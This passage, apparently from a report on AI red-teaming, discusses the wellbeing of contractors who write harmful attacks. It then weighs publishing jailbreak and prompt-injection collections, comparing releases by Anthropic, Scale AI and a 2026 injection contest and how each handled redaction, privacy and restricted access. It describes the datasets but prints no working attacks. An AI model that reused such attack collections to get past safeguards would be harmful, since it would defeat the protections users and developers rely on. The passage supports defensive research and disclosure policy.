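Counselling is the most obvious support to offer, but its benefits are hard to measure. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of content moderators in which those who talked to colleagues, and those who had mental health services available, were less distressed, but using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that counselling fails. Other moderators avoided counselling because they feared upsetting the counsellor or thought their employer would hear what they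 said. Gillespie and colleagues therefore object when organisers of red-teaming events treat unused on-call therapists as proof that nobody needed them. A counsellor who is independent of both vendor and client, and already knows this kind of material, would remove some of the reasons for avoiding counselling.

Talking to colleagues is an inexpensive form of support, but confidentiality agreements can discourage it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may not prevent workers from discussing how the work made them feel. Contractors who are worried about breaching an agreement are unlikely to rely on that, so the agreement should say that workers may discuss their health and working conditions with anyone, as long as they don't reveal the attacks.

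Protecting workers can conflict with collecting the most useful attacks. Redwood concluded that paying more for severe harms would have improved its data, but doing so also pays people to imagine worse things. STAR matched reviewers to the group that an attack targeted, which meant asking them to read abuse about people like themselves. One *AURA* participant warned that seeing such material repeatedly could have long-term effects. The developer can limit the exposure by hiring more people from each group and giving each person fewer conversations.

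In other cases, the same measure serves both aims. Another participant said that becoming hardened to harmful content can impair a worker's judgment. If hardened reviewers start approving content that once shocked them, the classifier will learn from those labels. The developer could detect this drift by mixing in cases whose correct labels are already settled, then offer those reviewers a rest or a change of subject instead of treating the drift as carelessness.

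Automation may not make the job easier. As programs take over routine attacks, Pendse and colleagues expect people to get the cases programs handle badly, which may be stranger and more disturbing. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies may spend less on supporting workers once they believe machines do the work.

### Arguments for and against publishing attacks

Any harm the work did to the people who wrote the attacks has already happened, which is one reason to get as much use as possible from the results. Other developers can train classifiers on published attacks, and researchers can use them to check a company's claims. Smaller groups often can't afford to collect their own. Weidinger and colleagues could compare STAR's coverage with Anthropic's only because Anthropic had released its data.

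Publication also helps people with bad intentions. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use their data to train a deliberately harmful model. In June 2022, an independent researcher trained a model, GPT-4chan, on posts from a notoriously racist and sexist message board. Published attacks can also reveal weaknesses in products that people are using, expose private information, or upset readers. Anthropic also listed bad press as a drawback, though that mainly affects the company. Ganguli and colleagues noted that these concerns give most organisations a strong reason not to share their findings.

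Three collections show how differently developers and researchers have weighed these arguments.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | Scale AI, 2024 | Prompt injection contest, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 38,961 conversations, including the model's replies | The attackers' side of 537 successful conversations | 95 successful attacks and the testing software |
| Removed or withheld | Text that looked like personal information | All model replies, and many attacks involving biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | All other attacks |
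| Special access | None described | Developers of the defences saw the results before publication | Participating labs get attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones; UK and US government institutes get everything |

### Anthropic's privacy filter

Anthropic searched its conversations for patterns typical of addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, birth dates and identity numbers. One pattern was a US state's abbreviation followed by a five-digit postcode. Staff read a sample of the matches and found that the model had invented some of the addresses. They couldn't easily check other details, such as social security numbers, so they removed every match.

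A filter like this is quick and consistent, but it matches only the form of the text. It misses a sentence that names a private person and repeats a rumour about them, and it can remove harmless numbers that look like identity numbers. A developer releasing similar data today could add a search for names and have people read the conversations most likely to contain private details, such as attempts to extract personal information.

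Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were using language models, who generally favoured releasing the data. They still felt that they had decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such decisions. Their choice is a limited precedent because the largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters and often made things up. The same attacks on a current model with weak safeguards might produce instructions that work, which would make publishing the replies much harder to defend.

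### Scale's redactions

Scale removed the models' replies but kept the attackers' messages and comments, each attack's main tactic and the time it took. Lawyers checked the collection against US export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information. Li and colleagues argued that the release posed "low marginal risk" because many other collections of handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating.

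That argument is reasonable for familiar tactics on ordinary subjects but weaker for a new tactic. Every later publisher can also repeat it by citing earlier releases. Removing the replies avoids publishing dangerous answers, but someone can still send the attack to another model to get a new answer.

The redactions also make the data less useful for defence. Without the model's replies, outsiders can't check whether an attack succeeded or train a classifier to screen replies. The public version also has few examples from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for training a classifier, and missing an attack in these areas could do the most harm. A developer could keep those examples in a restricted set for researchers who agree to conditions on storage and use.

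### The contest's split

The organisers of the prompt injection contest released the least data to the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* explains that the 95 public attacks, about 1% of all the successful ones, all worked against Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model in the contest. Because they failed on the closed models, they pose little danger to those models, but they are also a poor guide to the attacks those models need to resist.

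Giving each lab the attacks on its own models lets it fix its models' weaknesses without revealing them to competitors. But attacks that beat a robust model such as Claude Opus 4.5 often work on other companies' models too. Under this split, OpenAI wouldn't receive one of those attacks unless an entrant had also used it against an OpenAI or open-weight model.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can see the whole collection, so they could warn a company about an attack found on a rival's model. The organisers also offer to run the full benchmark on request, so a developer can learn how its model scores without seeing the attacks. To fix any weaknesses, though, the developer would need some examples, or at least descriptions of the tactics.

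None of the three teams measured how much its release would help attackers. A developer could get a rough idea by giving one group of testers the proposed release and another group only public material, then comparing how quickly each breaks a current system. If the release makes little difference, the case for publishing is strong. If it helps a lot, the developer can share the attacks with the companies whose systems they break and give those companies time to respond before publishing.

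### Protecting the people who wrote the attacks

Publishing a collection of attacks can also reveal who wrote them. Researchers need to know which attacks came from the same person, but a contractor who wrote racist messages for pay won't want their name linked to those messages. Replacing names with random identifiers helps, but may not be enough for the most prolific writers. Geva and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognise their style.

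The note that accompanies Anthropic's data says that the views in it aren't those of Anthropic or its employees. A similar sentence could explain that the contractors were playing a role. Developers should tell contractors before they start whether their attacks may become public, and remove personal remarks from any comments they publish. They should keep the list linking contractors' names to identifiers separate from the attacks, and delete it once payments and audits are complete.
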